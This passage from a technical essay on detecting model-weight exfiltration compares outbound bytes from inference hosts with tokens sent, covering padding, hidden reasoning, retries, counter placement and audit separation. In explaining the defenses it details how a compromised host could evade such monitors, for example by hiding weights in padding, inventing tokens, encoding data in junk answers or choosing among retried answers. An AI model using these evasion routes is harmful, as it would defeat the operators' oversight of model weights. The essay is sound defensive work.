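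Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* illustrates the problem with two packets from its own service. The token "Port" produced a packet of 95 bytes, and the token "ug" produced one of 93. Without the letters, each packet is 91 bytes, so an eavesdropper who knows the format can calculate the length of each token. Cloudflare responded by adding a field named "p", which contains a string of random length, to every message.

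McDonald and Bar Or then found that an eavesdropper could often recognize a conversation's topic even when a service grouped several tokens together. They trained classifiers to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from thousands of unrelated ones. For 17 of the 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98 percent on a measure where 100 is perfect. McDonald and Bar Or warned the providers in June 2025, and by October OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft had introduced defenses. OpenAI's streams now include a field called "obfuscation" by default. OpenAI's *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions*, a reference page for one of its programming libraries, says that the field adds a small overhead and that customers who trust their network can turn it off.

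Padding can take up more bytes than the text itself. The seven padded messages shown in Cloudflare's post contain a total of 47 bytes of text and 136 bytes of padding, or about 19 bytes of padding per message. If the example host added that average amount to every one-token message, it would send about 17 GB of padding a day, nearly five times as much as its text.

If no host were compromised, random padding lengths would average out over many messages, and an operator who knew the true average could predict a whole day's padding to within about half a megabyte. But customers who turn padding off change the average, and a compromised host could always use the maximum length instead of a random one and fill the padding with pieces of the weights.

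To balance the totals, the gateway therefore has to record the length of the padding in each message and add it to the expected bytes. It should measure the padding itself instead of relying on a figure from the host. It also has to check the contents, because a host that can fill the field with any characters can hide data in padding whose length is recorded correctly. In Cloudflare's examples, the padding is always the alphabet followed by the digits, cut off at a random point, so only its length can carry information.

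Padding at the gateway avoids these problems. Cloudflare's AI Gateway, which sits between customers and other companies' models, already does this. With gateway padding, the inference host sends unpadded, predictable messages over the internal link, and the gateway counts the bytes before adding the padding. Eavesdroppers on the internet see only the padded version. This protects less against someone who can watch the internal link, but such a person is already inside the provider's network.

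Padding does not fully protect privacy, so providers may try other defenses that change the byte count. In McDonald and Bar Or's tests, random padding lowered the classifier's score on one model only from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. Sending five tokens at a time had a similar effect on another model, as did inserting fake messages at random intervals. The fake messages typically doubled or tripled traffic. They contain no tokens, so a monitor that did not account for them would count them all as surplus.

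Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) show in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* that the problem persists. They recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges with ten open models on their own servers. Using only packet sizes and timing, a classifier identified the model with 97.7 percent accuracy and which of six types of prompt it had received with 76.7 percent accuracy. Larger batches are the most convenient defense for the byte comparison because they also reduce the envelope.

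Padding every message to the same size would hide the most from eavesdroppers. It would also make the total number of bytes exactly predictable, since it would equal the number of messages times their size. But a host could replace the padding with stolen data without changing the total, so the comparison would not detect the theft. The gateway would still have to check that the padding was empty.

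### Log probabilities, tool calls and images

Some answers contain much more than text. A customer of OpenAI's API can ask for log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token and its main alternatives. Each alternative takes about 60 bytes, because the API sends the token as text, again as a list of byte values, and then its score. With 20 alternatives, one four-byte token brings about 1.3 KB of extra data, and a thief could hide more in the last digits of the scores. When a model calls a tool, the host sends the request as JSON inside JSON, with a backslash before every inner quotation mark. Web search results in Anthropic's streams include encrypted content that the model did not write, and both companies' streams can contain long strings, such as signatures or encrypted reasoning, that look random to anyone without the key. Images add the most bytes. OpenAI sends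 them as base64, which uses four characters for every three bytes, so a 1 MB image becomes 1.33 MB, about the size of 330,000 tokens of text. It can also send several partial versions before the final one. An operator should measure each of these kinds of output separately and give it its own limit, or serve images from different hosts, because a single average covering both chat answers and images would be far too high for the chat answers.

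## Unsent tokens, cancelled answers and repeated transmissions

Even if an operator measures every byte of text exactly, an honest host's outbound bytes may not match its generated tokens, because some tokens never leave the host and some bytes carry no new tokens. Counting unsent tokens makes the expected number of outbound bytes too high, which gives a thief room to hide data. The expected number is too low if the operator leaves out repeated or background traffic, and this causes false alarms.

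The totals come from counters in different places. The inference engine, the program that runs the model on the host, counts the tokens it generates. The gateway counts the tokens it receives, the billing system counts what the customer owes, and a monitor on the link counts bytes. *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), a draft that has since expired, proposed standard definitions for such measurements and ruled out direct comparisons between figures taken at different points in a system. The draft is about performance, but the rule applies equally to detecting theft.

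### Reasoning that customers pay for and never see

Hidden reasoning is usually the largest source of unsent tokens. According to OpenAI, its models may use a few hundred reasoning tokens on a simple problem and tens of thousands on a complex one. Customers can't see these tokens but pay for them as output. If a model reaches its token limit while still reasoning, the customer pays but gets no answer.

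*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the usage record of one answer from OpenAI's o4-mini. The customer paid for 2,950 output tokens, 2,624 for hidden reasoning and 326 for the answer. At four bytes per token, the answer was about 1.3 KB of text, but all the billed tokens would come to 11.8 KB.

An operator can't fix this by dividing the billed total by a standard ratio, because the ratio varies too much. In a production workload of the open model DeepSeek-R1, *ServeGen* (2025) found that reasoning was on average up to four times as long as the answer. The ratios for individual requests clustered around two values, so the average described few of them well. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured ratios of 25 to 46 on four OpenAI models. Harder questions also take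 more reasoning. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) sampled 100,000 responses from a Meta dataset of reasoning problems and found that 43 percent contained more than 5,000 reasoning tokens.

Suppose a host generates 864 million tokens a day and four in five are hidden reasoning. It sends about 0.7 GB of text, but an estimate based on billed tokens would be 3.5 GB. A thief could send the other 2.8 GB without exceeding the estimate. Across 1,000 such hosts, a thief could send a one-terabyte model in under nine hours. The expected total should therefore be calculated from the tokens that reach the gateway rather than from billed tokens.

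### Reasoning that leaves the host in another form

Reasoning that customers can't read may still leave the host. Anthropic's current models return an empty reasoning field by default, but Anthropic's *Thinking* explains that each block also has a signature containing an encrypted copy of the full text. The customer's program later sends the signature back so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning when it isn't storing the conversation.

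Anthropic does not give a typical size for these signatures. If the encrypted copy takes four bytes per reasoning token and base64 encoding adds a third, 2,000 reasoning tokens become about 10.7 KB, while a 500-token answer is only 2 KB. An operator who expects only the answer will see a large false surplus if the host also sends the signature.

It is safer to encrypt the reasoning at the gateway than on the host, because the host then sends ordinary text, which the gateway can count and a verifier can check. If the host encrypts the reasoning, a thief can replace it with pieces of the weights, and the result will look just as random. The gateway would need the key to decrypt each copy and count its tokens.

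Reasoning summaries cause a further mismatch. Customers can ask for a readable summary of a model's reasoning, and a different Anthropic model writes it. If that model runs on a second host, the first host must send out its full reasoning, and the second sends out the summary. The customer pays for the original reasoning tokens but not for the summary, so the bill doesn't match what either host sent.

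### Rejected drafts and unchosen answers

Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a larger one to check, also produces tokens that stay on the host. In the standard method, which *LK Losses* (2026) describes, the large model accepts a drafted token with probability

min(1, p/q)

where p is the probability that the large model gives the token and q is the probability that the small model gave it. The first rejection also discards every drafted token after it. The large model then supplies the next token itself.

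Suppose the small model drafts four tokens at a time and each has a 70 percent chance of acceptance once the ones before it have passed. On average, the large model accepts 1.77 of the four and adds one, so the host sends 2.77 tokens and discards 2.23. The example host sends 864 million tokens a day. If its engine also counted discarded drafts, it would overcount by about 690 million tokens, enough to account for 2.8 GB of extra outbound data. Gaikwad notes that acceptance rates are higher for code than for creative writing, so this error would vary with customers' requests. Counting tokens at the gateway avoids the error because rejected drafts never reach the gateway.

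The engine can also count the same token twice. A host that runs short of memory may set aside a half-finished answer and later recompute the tokens it had already generated, but the customer receives those tokens only once.

Some services generate several candidate answers and return the best. If one host generates eight candidates of 500 tokens each and sends only the best, 3,500 tokens never leave it. But if a separate machine chooses, all eight leave the host and count as sent. The customer sees the same result in both cases, and the bill may also be the same. OpenAI's "pro" mode, for example, charges for all the model work that goes into the final answer. Each candidate therefore needs its own identifier, linked to the customer's original request.

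### Answers cut off partway

When a customer disconnects, the host may stop generating the answer at once or continue to the end. OpenAI says that closing the connection cancels an ordinary response. A reply in the OpenAI forum thread *Api Billing for streaming if I close connection midway* says the customer may still pay for two or three tokens in transit, which is about ten bytes of text.

OpenAI's background mode, meant for long tasks, keeps the model working after the connection drops. Even an explicit cancellation may not stop it. Jha (2025), in *unexpected behavior in background responses api*, described cancelling a background job within a second of starting it. The service listed the job as cancelled, but a few minutes later listed it as completed and returned the full answer. Jha had expected the prompt to use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens, or 40 to 80 KB if they were all text. This is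 one user's report and may reflect a temporary bug, but an operator who stopped counting tokens at the cancellation would have missed the whole answer.

Organizations that run their own models can have the same problem. The blog post *The Cancellation Tax* (tianpan.co, 2026) advises them to connect the gateway's disconnection signal to the engine's stop command, and says that most teams haven't done so. The gateway and the engine need to share a request identifier, which every program between them has to pass along. Without that connection, the host may keep sending the gateway an answer that nobody will read.

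The blog post recommends recording delivered tokens and paid tokens separately. To detect theft, the operator also needs a count of the tokens that reached the gateway, whether or not the customer received them.

### One interrupted answer in each ledger

Suppose a model generates 2,000 reasoning tokens, which stay on the host, and then starts a 500-token answer. The connection fails after 300 tokens of the answer, and the host stops generating. The gateway retries the request from the beginning, and the model generates another 2,000 reasoning tokens and the complete answer. The table leaves out envelopes and assumes four bytes per token.

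| Ledger | First attempt | Retry | Total tokens | Text implied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | 2,300 | 2,500 | 4,800 | 19.2 KB | 16 KB too high |
| Sent | 300 | 500 | 800 | 3.2 KB | none |
| Billed, if the provider charges for both attempts | 2,300 | 2,500 | 4,800 | 19.2 KB | 16 KB too high |
| Billed, if the provider charges only for the retry | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 10 KB | 6.8 KB too high |
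| Completed answer | 0 | 500 | 500 | 2 KB | 1.2 KB too low |

Even if the provider charges only for the retry, a limit based on the billed total would allow 6.8 KB of unexplained traffic, more than twice the text that the host sent. If it charges for both attempts, the limit would allow 16 KB. An operator who counted only the completed answer would undercount the text sent and find a surplus of 1.2 KB on a host that leaked nothing.

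With encrypted reasoning, both attempts would also include a signature, because Anthropic's streams send it just before the text of the answer. If the host produced these signatures, together they would add about 21 KB to the 3.2 KB of text.

### Retransmissions and replayed answers

TCP sends a packet again if no acknowledgement arrives in time. The gateway's software still receives the data only once. The byte monitor counts both copies if the first was lost between the monitor and the gateway, but only the second if the first was lost before reaching the monitor.

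Providers don't publish loss rates for these links. On the example host, which sends 5.3 GB a day, retransmitting one packet in 1,000 would add about 5 MB. But a compromised host could fake retransmissions to send extra data. A genuine retransmission repeats the same encrypted bytes, and TCP numbers every byte in a connection, so the monitor can recognize a repeated range and check that it matches the first copy. The monitor should count retransmitted bytes itself, because the host's count could be false.

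Services can also repeat part of an answer on purpose. If the connection drops in OpenAI's background mode, the customer's program can reconnect and ask for everything after a given event number. A customer who already has 300 tokens of a 500-token answer would normally ask for the remaining 200, but could ask for all 500 again. OpenAI allows this only for a limited time. In the forum thread *[stream, background] This response can no longer be streamed*, a developer reports an error message about a five-minute limit on replaying responses.

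A replay adds traffic on the host's link only if the provider stores the answer on the host. If the copy is at the gateway, the customer receives the text twice but the host sends it only once. A host that replays a stored answer sends text without running the model, so the gateway should record the replay under the original identifier and check that the text is unchanged. The same applies to a cache that returns a saved answer when another customer asks the same question. It's easier to keep all such copies off the inference hosts. Prefix caching, which saves the model's work on the beginning of a prompt, needs no adjustment because the model still generates a new answer.

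### Traffic that belongs to no answer

The surplus formula uses a single allowance, K, for all other traffic. The earlier example set K at 0.1 GB a day. Acknowledgements of incoming prompts alone could exceed that, because prompts are often much longer than answers. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that prompts ranged from about 100 to 100,000 tokens, while most answers had between 10 and 1,000 tokens.

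The ratio of prompt length to answer length also differs between models. In the same study, MiniMax-M2.5 received longer prompts and gave shorter answers, as is typical of coding work, while DeepSeek-R1 tended to give long answers. An allowance based on output tokens would therefore be too small for hosts running MiniMax or too large for those running DeepSeek. The monitor can set the allowance correctly by counting incoming packets.

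The next table estimates the main kinds of non-answer traffic on the example host. The figures are illustrative, because providers don't publish theirs.

| Traffic | Assumption | Size per day | How to account for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgements of prompts | Ten input tokens per output token | 0.84 GB | Allow one empty packet for every two that arrive |
| Health checks | A 200-byte reply every second | 17 MB | Multiply the number of checks by a fixed size |
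| Performance data | 50 KB every 15 seconds | 0.29 GB | Set a limit for the monitoring server's address |
| Logs of full answers | One uncompressed copy of each | 3.5 GB | Make the copies at the gateway instead |

The link monitor measures all of this traffic, which the token counters don't record. During long reasoning, a service may also send small "keepalive" messages to hold the connection open while the customer waits. OpenAI numbers these messages separately from the events that make up the answer, so they are easy to exclude from the text.

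A separate allowance for each kind of traffic leaves less spare capacity for a thief to use, especially if each allowance covers only one destination and message format. If all the rows in the table shared one allowance of 4.6 GB, a thief could turn off the full logs and send 3.5 GB of weights in their place. The monitor can also verify that acknowledgement packets are empty and that health check replies have the expected contents.

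### Putting each byte in the right record

To count retries and cancellations correctly, the gateway should give every request an identifier and every attempt its own number. The ledger then adds up the tokens from all attempts at a request. If it kept only one entry per request, the retry in the example would overwrite the first attempt's 300 tokens.

Hidden reasoning is another reason to count text as it reaches the gateway. If a model reasons from 12:02 to 12:06 and then sends its answer, an engine using five-minute periods counts most of the tokens before 12:05, but all the bytes of the answer leave afterward. The bill may arrive even later, or list the whole request under its start time. A replay should be counted in the period when the host resends it, even if the original answer was in an earlier one.

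The two counters will never end their counting periods at exactly the same moment. The example host sends about 61 KB a second, so a one-second difference would cause an error of about 61 KB, or about 0.3 percent of a five-minute total. The error does not build up in a running total.

### Why retries need a budget

To account for retries, the operator should count the actual attempts rather than add a fixed percentage to the expected total. A 5 percent allowance would be about 265 MB a day on the example host. A thief who controlled 1,000 such hosts could use that allowance to send a one-terabyte model in under four days, even if no request ever failed.

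A compromised host can, however, cause retries by breaking the connection partway through an answer. When the gateway resends the request, the host can send another few hundred tokens. The bytes match the tokens on each attempt, but each attempt gives the host more text in which to hide data.

Retries also let a host choose among answers. If it can generate 16 answers to the same prompt and send any one of them, its choice conveys four bits, since 2⁴ is 16. Every token passes verification because the model did generate the answer. On its own, this method leaks data very slowly. A host that generated 864 million tokens a day in 500-token answers, and sent one answer from each pair, would leak about 108 KB a day. A thousand such hosts would need about 25 years to send a terabyte.

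The larger risk is that a host with unlimited attempts could search for answers with unusually many near-ties between tokens, which can hide more data. Rinberg and colleagues calculated their tighter limits on leakage by assuming that the host can't search for long. They suggest enforcing this by requiring the host to produce tokens at some minimum rate, and they want retry budgets to be "bounded and auditable".

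Verification can itself cause retries. As one option, Rinberg and colleagues mention holding back an answer that fails the check and generating it again. Each failure then gives the host another attempt, so these retries should count toward the same budget.

A workable budget might allow two retries per request, with an alarm when a host's retry rate is well above that of similar hosts. The gateway should decide when to retry, and it should reuse the original trusted seed so that a broken connection doesn't give the host a new set of random choices. Under the one-in-one-out rule, the gateway would send each retry as a new request, and the host could answer it only once. A retry by the customer's own program would count toward that customer's usage limit.

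The gateway also has to log failed attempts. If the verifier checked only completed answers, a host could hide data in the first 300 tokens, break the connection once the thief's partner had received them, and send an honest answer on the retry.

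## Where the two counts must be taken

An attacker who controls a host can hide the surplus by falsifying either count. In the earlier example, a host that normally sends 5.3 GB a day also sent 50 GB of stolen data. The attacker could bring R close to zero by having the host report only 5.3 GB, if the monitor used the host's byte count, or by adding 12.5 billion invented tokens, if it used the host's token count.

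A false byte count is harder to notice than invented tokens, because the host would report the same 5.3 GB as on a normal day. With invented tokens, the host would appear to generate about 155,000 tokens a second instead of 10,000. But a thief who sends less data needs fewer invented tokens, and could invent messages instead. At 200 bytes per envelope, 250 million extra messages would account for the same 50 GB. The operator therefore has to count bytes, tokens and messages outside the host.

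### Five places to count bytes

| Place | What it sees | What encryption hides | What an attacker must control to falsify the count | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host's operating system | Traffic that programs send through it | Little, since it can read most programs' memory | The host | Exact at best, but can miss some fast transfers |
| Network card with its own processor | Traffic through that card | The text, unless the card does the encrypting | The card's software | Exact |
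| Switch port | Everything the host sends on that cable | The text, but not sizes or addresses | The switch | Exact |
| Gateway | Only messages addressed to it | Nothing, since it decrypts them | The gateway | Exact for text, but packet headers need a separate count |
| Optical tap | Everything on that fiber | The text, but not sizes or addresses | Every monitor connected to the tap, or the fiber itself | Exact if the monitor keeps up |

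The operating system is the most convenient place to count outbound bytes because it already keeps totals for each network connection, but an attacker who has taken over the host controls those totals. Adding security software to the host doesn't solve this. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that software alone can't isolate a confidential program, because one kernel module (code that runs in the core of the operating system) can disable or bypass another. A kernel module that counts bytes has the same weakness. The totals can also be wrong on an uncompromised host. Fast transfers between servers often use RDMA, in which the network card reads a program's memory directly, and the operating system may not count those bytes.

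A hardware enclave, an isolated environment whose memory even the operating system can't read, offers a more trustworthy count on the host. The hardware can sign a statement of which code the enclave loaded. The operator can include a byte counter in that code and release the key to the weights only to an enclave with the right signed statement, so an attacker who removed the counter would lose access to the weights. The counter has to be part of the program because enclaves turn off the debugging features that an outside monitor would need. However, the signed statement covers only the code that was loaded. If an attacker can exploit a flaw to take control of that code while it runs, they control the counter too.

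A network card with its own processor runs separate software, so someone who takes over the host's operating system doesn't automatically control the card. The operator has to make sure the host can't update the card's software or reset its totals. The card also counts only its own traffic, so its totals would leave out anything sent through an ordinary second card in the same server.

The switch port at the other end of the host's cable is probably the best single place to count outbound bytes. It counts everything that arrives, whichever program sent it. To falsify the count, an attacker who controls the host must also take over the switch, which usually has different software and passwords and offers no services to customers. Most data centers already have the equipment.

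The gateway can count text as well as bytes, but it is more exposed than the switch. In many designs it accepts connections from the internet. The draft *Performance Benchmarking Profiles for Large Language Model Serving Systems* (Gaikwad, 2026) lists decryption, authentication, load balancing, caching and retries among a gateway's jobs, and each of these adds code that could contain a flaw.

An optical tap splits off some of the light in a fiber and sends it to a separate monitor. The splitter has no software, so nobody can reprogram it remotely, and the monitor's software can be very simple. Redwood Research's essay on upload limits suggests keeping such monitors off the internet and attaching a display for staff to read in person. If several monitors share a fiber, an attacker has to falsify all of them to avoid a discrepancy. The main practical problem is that a monitor may miss packets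 on a busy link and count too few bytes. Comparing its total with the switch's would reveal this.

### Traffic between hosts

A byte count at the switch port may include a lot of traffic that never leaves the provider's group of inference hosts. Some providers process prompts on one set of machines and generate answers on another. After each prompt, the first set sends the second its KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every token so far. In Gaikwad's example of a model with 70 billion parameters, the cache takes up 5.24 MB per token, or about 21 GB for a prompt of 4,096 tokens. That is four times what the example host sends to the gateway in a day. Many models have caches several times smaller, but the cache for a single long prompt could still contain more bytes than hours of answers.

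The operator can use separate cables for this internal traffic and for answers, but the internal network must then have no route to the outside. Every cable that leaves the group needs a byte counter, because a thief could copy the weights to a neighboring host and send them out from there.

### Exact counters and sampled records

Network equipment produces two kinds of traffic data that are easy to confuse. Interface counters add up every byte that passes through a port. Flow records show which machines communicated and how much they sent, but many systems estimate the amounts from a random sample of packets.

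*The Interfaces Group MIB* (McCloghrie and Kastenholz, 2000) defines the standard interface counters. Each port has running totals of bytes received and bytes sent, including the framing around each packet. The switch counts from its own side of the cable, so the bytes that a host sends are in the switch's "received" total. An operator who read the "sent" total by mistake would measure incoming prompts instead. The standard makes the counters read-only for anyone querying the switch, but someone who controls the switch's software could still change them.

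The operator should use the 64-bit versions of these counters. A 32-bit counter returns to zero after 4.29 GB, which Cisco says can take as little as 34 seconds on a link of one gigabit a second. At 10 gigabits a second it takes about 3.4 seconds, so the counter could return to zero 87 times between two readings five minutes apart. A thief who sent exactly 4.29 GB between those readings would leave the counter showing the same number as legitimate traffic alone. A 64-bit counter would take more than 400 years to return to zero at the same speed.

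Counters can also restart, for example when the switch's management software does. The standard includes a field that records when this last happened. A monitor that doesn't check this field might mistake a restart for a quiet period and miss whatever the host sent since the previous reading. The monitor should raise an alarm unless someone scheduled the restart.

Sampled records are less accurate over short periods. Phaal and Panchen, in *Packet Sampling Basics*, explain a common method in which the switch examines one packet in every N on average and multiplies the result by N. With 95 percent confidence, the error in the estimated number of packets is at most about

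196 × √(1/c) percent

where c is the number of sampled packets of the kind being measured. A thousand samples give an error of about 6 percent, whether they represent a million packets or a billion.

The example host sends about 30,000 packets in five minutes if each message fits in one packet. Sampling one in 1,000 gives 30 samples and an error of up to 36 percent, or about 6.5 MB. Over a day there are 8,640 samples, and the error falls to about 2 percent, or 110 MB. The error in bytes is larger if packets vary in size. Sachs and Raz (2025), in *VPC Flow Logs*, a guide to Google Cloud's traffic records, give the formula

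196 × √((CV² + 1)/c) percent

where CV is the standard deviation of packet sizes divided by their mean. If CV is 1, the errors grow by about 40 percent. These errors wouldn't hide the 50 GB theft, which adds 174 MB every five minutes, but they could hide a much slower one.

Flow records may still be the best data available to a company that rents its machines and can't read the cloud provider's switches. Google samples traffic outside the rented machine, so an attacker who controls only that machine can't edit the results. The sampling rate falls as the physical server gets busier. Sachs and Raz report that an estimate based on 10,000 packets is usually within 7 percent on the median server, but can be off by 54 percent on the busiest one in a thousand. With a million packets, those errors fall to 1 and 5 percent. Customers can also discard some records to save money, which makes the estimates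 worse. An attacker with the right administrator account could use that setting to reduce the monitor's accuracy without turning it off.

One monitoring system may supply both counter records and packet samples. ManualsLib's *sFlow Sampling*, a page from a Dell switch manual, describes a standard called sFlow that sends both in the same messages. The operator should use the counter records for B. The samples are useful after an alarm because they show where the extra traffic went, which a port's total doesn't show.

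### Where the token count can come from

The host's own report is the most detailed token count because it can include hidden reasoning and rejected drafts. An operator should collect it to compare with the gateway's count, but never use it to calculate the expected bytes. If the host reports sending far more tokens than the gateway received, someone has probably tampered with the host or the gateway, or the software has a serious bug.

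If the billing system copies its figures from the host, billing records don't provide an independent count, even if a different department keeps them. The operator needs to trace each billed number back to the machine that first counted it. Even an accurate bill may include tokens that never left the host.

Customers can count the tokens in the answers they receive if the tokenizer is public. The provider can't rely on these counts, because a customer working with the thief would confirm any number. But it can run test accounts that look like ordinary customers and compare the text they receive with the gateway's log, which could reveal a compromised gateway. Customers' bills provide another check, since invented tokens must either appear on someone's bill or belong to no customer.

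A host cannot plausibly report more tokens than its hardware can generate. If tests show that the example host can generate at most 15,000 tokens a second, it could not have generated the 155,000 a second needed to explain a 50 GB surplus. But a host that normally generates 10,000 could still report 5,000 invented tokens a second, or 432 million a day. At about six bytes each for text and envelope, these would account for 2.6 GB of stolen data a day. A thousand such hosts could send a one-terabyte model in about nine hours, so the limit is too loose to replace an actual count of generated tokens.

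The limit also depends on the workload. In an example from Gaikwad, a small model drafts five tokens at a time, and the large model runs 2.7 times as often per token when it accepts 30 percent of the drafts as when it accepts 80 percent. A limit measured on text that is hard to predict would therefore be too low for easy text. Gaikwad also notes that a system might manage 2,000 output tokens a second but only 50 requests, so the operator should set a separate limit for requests.

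The best source for the token count is a recount at the gateway, which runs the tokenizer on the text that arrived and ignores the host's figure. Invented tokens have no text, so the recount excludes them. The gateway should count the messages itself for the same reason.

### Junk text and traffic that avoids the gateway

A recount measures how much text arrived but doesn't show whether the model wrote it. A compromised host could answer an accomplice's prompts with junk text that encodes the weights. The byte and token counts would still agree because the junk contains real tokens in real messages.

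Suppose the accomplice's accounts receive 1 percent of the example host's output, or 8.6 million tokens a day. A freely chosen token can carry about 17 bits, so the host could send the accomplice 18 MB of stolen data a day. A thousand hosts could send a one-terabyte model in about 54 days, and none of them would show a surplus or generate an unusual number of tokens. Detecting this requires checking the text itself, for example with inference verification.

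The gateway cannot count traffic that bypasses it. Suppose the host sends the stolen 50 GB to a storage server through a second network port. The gateway still receives the usual 5.3 GB and the usual number of tokens. If the operator also counted bytes at the gateway, R would stay near zero while the weights left through the other port.

A byte count on the host's own cable includes traffic to every destination, while the gateway's token count covers only answers. Data sent anywhere other than the gateway adds to B but not to the expected bytes, so it appears as surplus. The operator has to count bytes on every cable, including the one to the management port, which administrators use to restart or repair a server remotely. Wireless hardware has no cable to measure, so the operator should remove it.

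### Research on auditing token bills

Researchers have studied false token counts mainly because customers pay for reasoning they can't see. A dishonest provider could bill for tokens the model never generated, or pad the reasoning with filler that takes little compute to generate.

*CoIn* (Sun, Wang et al., 2025) proposes an audit that doesn't reveal most of the reasoning. The provider divides the hidden tokens into blocks and uses a model chosen by the auditor to turn each token and block into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The provider then calculates a hash, or short fingerprint, of each token's embeddings. It combines these hashes into a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root hash remains.

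The provider gives the auditor the root hash. A customer who questions a bill picks some blocks and random tokens within them. The auditor asks the provider for those tokens' embeddings and the neighboring hashes needed to recalculate the root. If the result doesn't match the original root, the provider changed something after committing to it. Two small neural networks then check for filler by estimating whether the chosen tokens fit their block and whether the block fits the final answer. If a block fails, the auditor can check more blocks before deciding.

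CoIn's best-known result, a detection rate of 94.7 percent, is an average from the better of two decision rules in tests where the provider had added three fake tokens for every genuine one. When the provider forged only 10 percent of the tokens, the audit detected it 40.1 percent of the time. Genuine reasoning can fail the audit too, because some of it has little to do with the final answer. In separate tests, the two networks wrongly rejected about 12 and 17 percent of genuine samples. A provider that failed the full audit would have to show the original reasoning to clear itself. The audit also requires the provider's cooperation from the start, since only the provider can build the tree.

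Wang and colleagues developed PALACE, which doesn't need access to the reasoning during an audit. A small language model reads the prompt and the answer and estimates how many hidden tokens the provider needed. Separate versions handle mathematics, programming, medicine and general questions, and a classifier chooses among them. With Qwen2.5-1.5B as the auditing model, 88 percent of estimates for general questions were within 33 percent of the true number, compared with 64 percent for mathematics, 60 percent for medicine and 58 percent for programming. Errors partly cancel over many answers, but the totals were still off by about 5 to 17 percent. In training, PALACE learns from examples of reasoning that the provider supplies.

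Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that a dishonest provider can defeat CoIn, PALACE and a third kind of token audit. They recommend tying token counts to evidence that the audited party doesn't control. One option is a small metering program in a hardware enclave, which would count the tokens and sign a receipt for each request. They consider this weaker for hidden reasoning, because the receipt shows how many tokens the enclave processed but doesn't prove that the model generated them.

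### What carries over to weight theft

Independent evidence is just as necessary for detecting weight theft. A compromised host that supplies both the count and the data used to check it is in the same position as a dishonest provider. Metering receipts also have the same weakness here, because an enclave could correctly count the tokens in a junk answer and sign a valid receipt.

A provider investigating its own host avoids most of the difficulty of auditing bills because it has far more access than a customer. It owns the tokenizer, the gateway and the network, and it receives the full text of every answer, so it can count the sent tokens rather than estimate them. Hidden reasoning, which CoIn and PALACE were built to measure, doesn't add to the expected outbound bytes if it stays on the host.

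The published detection rates are also a poor guide to how well an audit would detect weight theft. A provider that inflates bills wants a large total, and Sun and colleagues argue that it has less reason to cheat when the gain is small. But a thief can benefit from small overstatements on many machines. If each of 1,000 example hosts overstated its sent tokens by 10 percent, the extra allowance would be about 0.5 GB per host per day, and together the hosts could send a one-terabyte model in two days. An audit that detects 40 percent of such cases might still raise an alarm quickly if it checked many answers, provided it rarely rejected genuine ones. Recounting tokens at the gateway would remove the extra allowance.

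### A minimal trustworthy arrangement

A provider could build a reasonably trustworthy comparison from equipment that it mostly has already:

- The switch supplies exact 64-bit byte counts and packet counts for every cable from each host.
- The gateway counts the text, tokens and messages that arrive, and ignores the host's figures.
- Optical taps measure the total on every fiber that leaves the group of hosts.
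- A separate accounting machine collects the readings, calculates R and records everything in a tamper-evident log.

The accounting machine doesn't need access to the weights, customer accounts or the internet. It should read the switch over an authenticated connection on a management network that the hosts can't reach. Otherwise a compromised host might impersonate the switch and send it false readings.

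The log makes it hard to change a reading afterward. Rinberg and colleagues propose keeping inference records in one Merkle tree and model versions in another. A trusted logging device would sign the hashes with a key that no other machine has. Other systems would keep copies of the hashes they had received and regularly check that those hashes were still in the log. An attacker who wanted to alter a past record would have to change all those copies too.

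The same method works for the 288,000 byte-count readings that a fleet of 1,000 hosts produces each day. If an attacker changes one reading from 192 MB to 18 MB, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. Anyone with a copy of the original root can detect the change. Checking one reading takes 19 neighboring hashes, or about 600 bytes with a common 32-byte hash.

Deleted readings are less of a problem because interface counters are running totals. If the 12:05 reading is missing, the difference between the 12:00 and 12:10 readings still includes all the bytes. But the log can't correct a reading that was false when it arrived, such as a switch reporting 18 MB when the host sent 192 MB, so the arrangement also needs the taps.

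Separate machines offer little protection if one administrator account controls them all. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that cloud operators who can't log in to a machine may still be able to shut it down, duplicate it or change its security settings through the cloud's administration system. The same account might be able to turn off traffic records or connect a host to a new network. At a minimum, one team should run the hosts, another the switches and taps, and a third the gateway and the log. No one should have administrator rights over more than one of these groups of systems, and changes to cables, counters or tolerances should need approval from two teams. The third team should also run the accounting machine, and the other two should keep copies of the log's root hashes.

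The table shows what an attacker could gain from controlling different parts of this arrangement.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker could hide | What could still reveal the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Host only | Data in the text of answers | Verification of the text |
| Host and switch | Extra bytes on the host's cable | The totals from the taps |
| Host and gateway | Extra bytes, by inventing tokens or messages | Test accounts, customers' bills and the hardware limit |
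| Host and accounting machine | The alarm | Another team's calculation from the original readings |
| Host, switch and every tap monitor | Any amount of extra traffic | Probably nothing in this arrangement, though a physical limit would still slow the theft |

A small company without three teams could give control of the log to an outside firm, or to a manager with no access to the hosts, and still prevent one stolen password from defeating the system. Either way, the company should test the separation. A tester with full control of a host and one team's passwords could send out a large file of random data and try to hide it. If the other teams can't find the transfer in their own records, the counts are not independent.

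## How small a leak the comparison can detect

Counters outside the host give the operator accurate totals of outbound bytes, but the operator still has to predict how many bytes the server should have sent. If a thief takes less in a day than the usual prediction error, that day's surplus looks normal, so the size of the error determines the smallest theft the operator can detect.

No provider has published its prediction error, so the examples here assume that the daily surplus R on each host has a standard deviation of 1 percent of the expected bytes. On about two in three days without theft, R is then between −1 and +1 percent of the expected bytes. The fleet has 1,000 hosts like the one in the earlier examples, each sending 864 million tokens a day, and the model takes up one terabyte.

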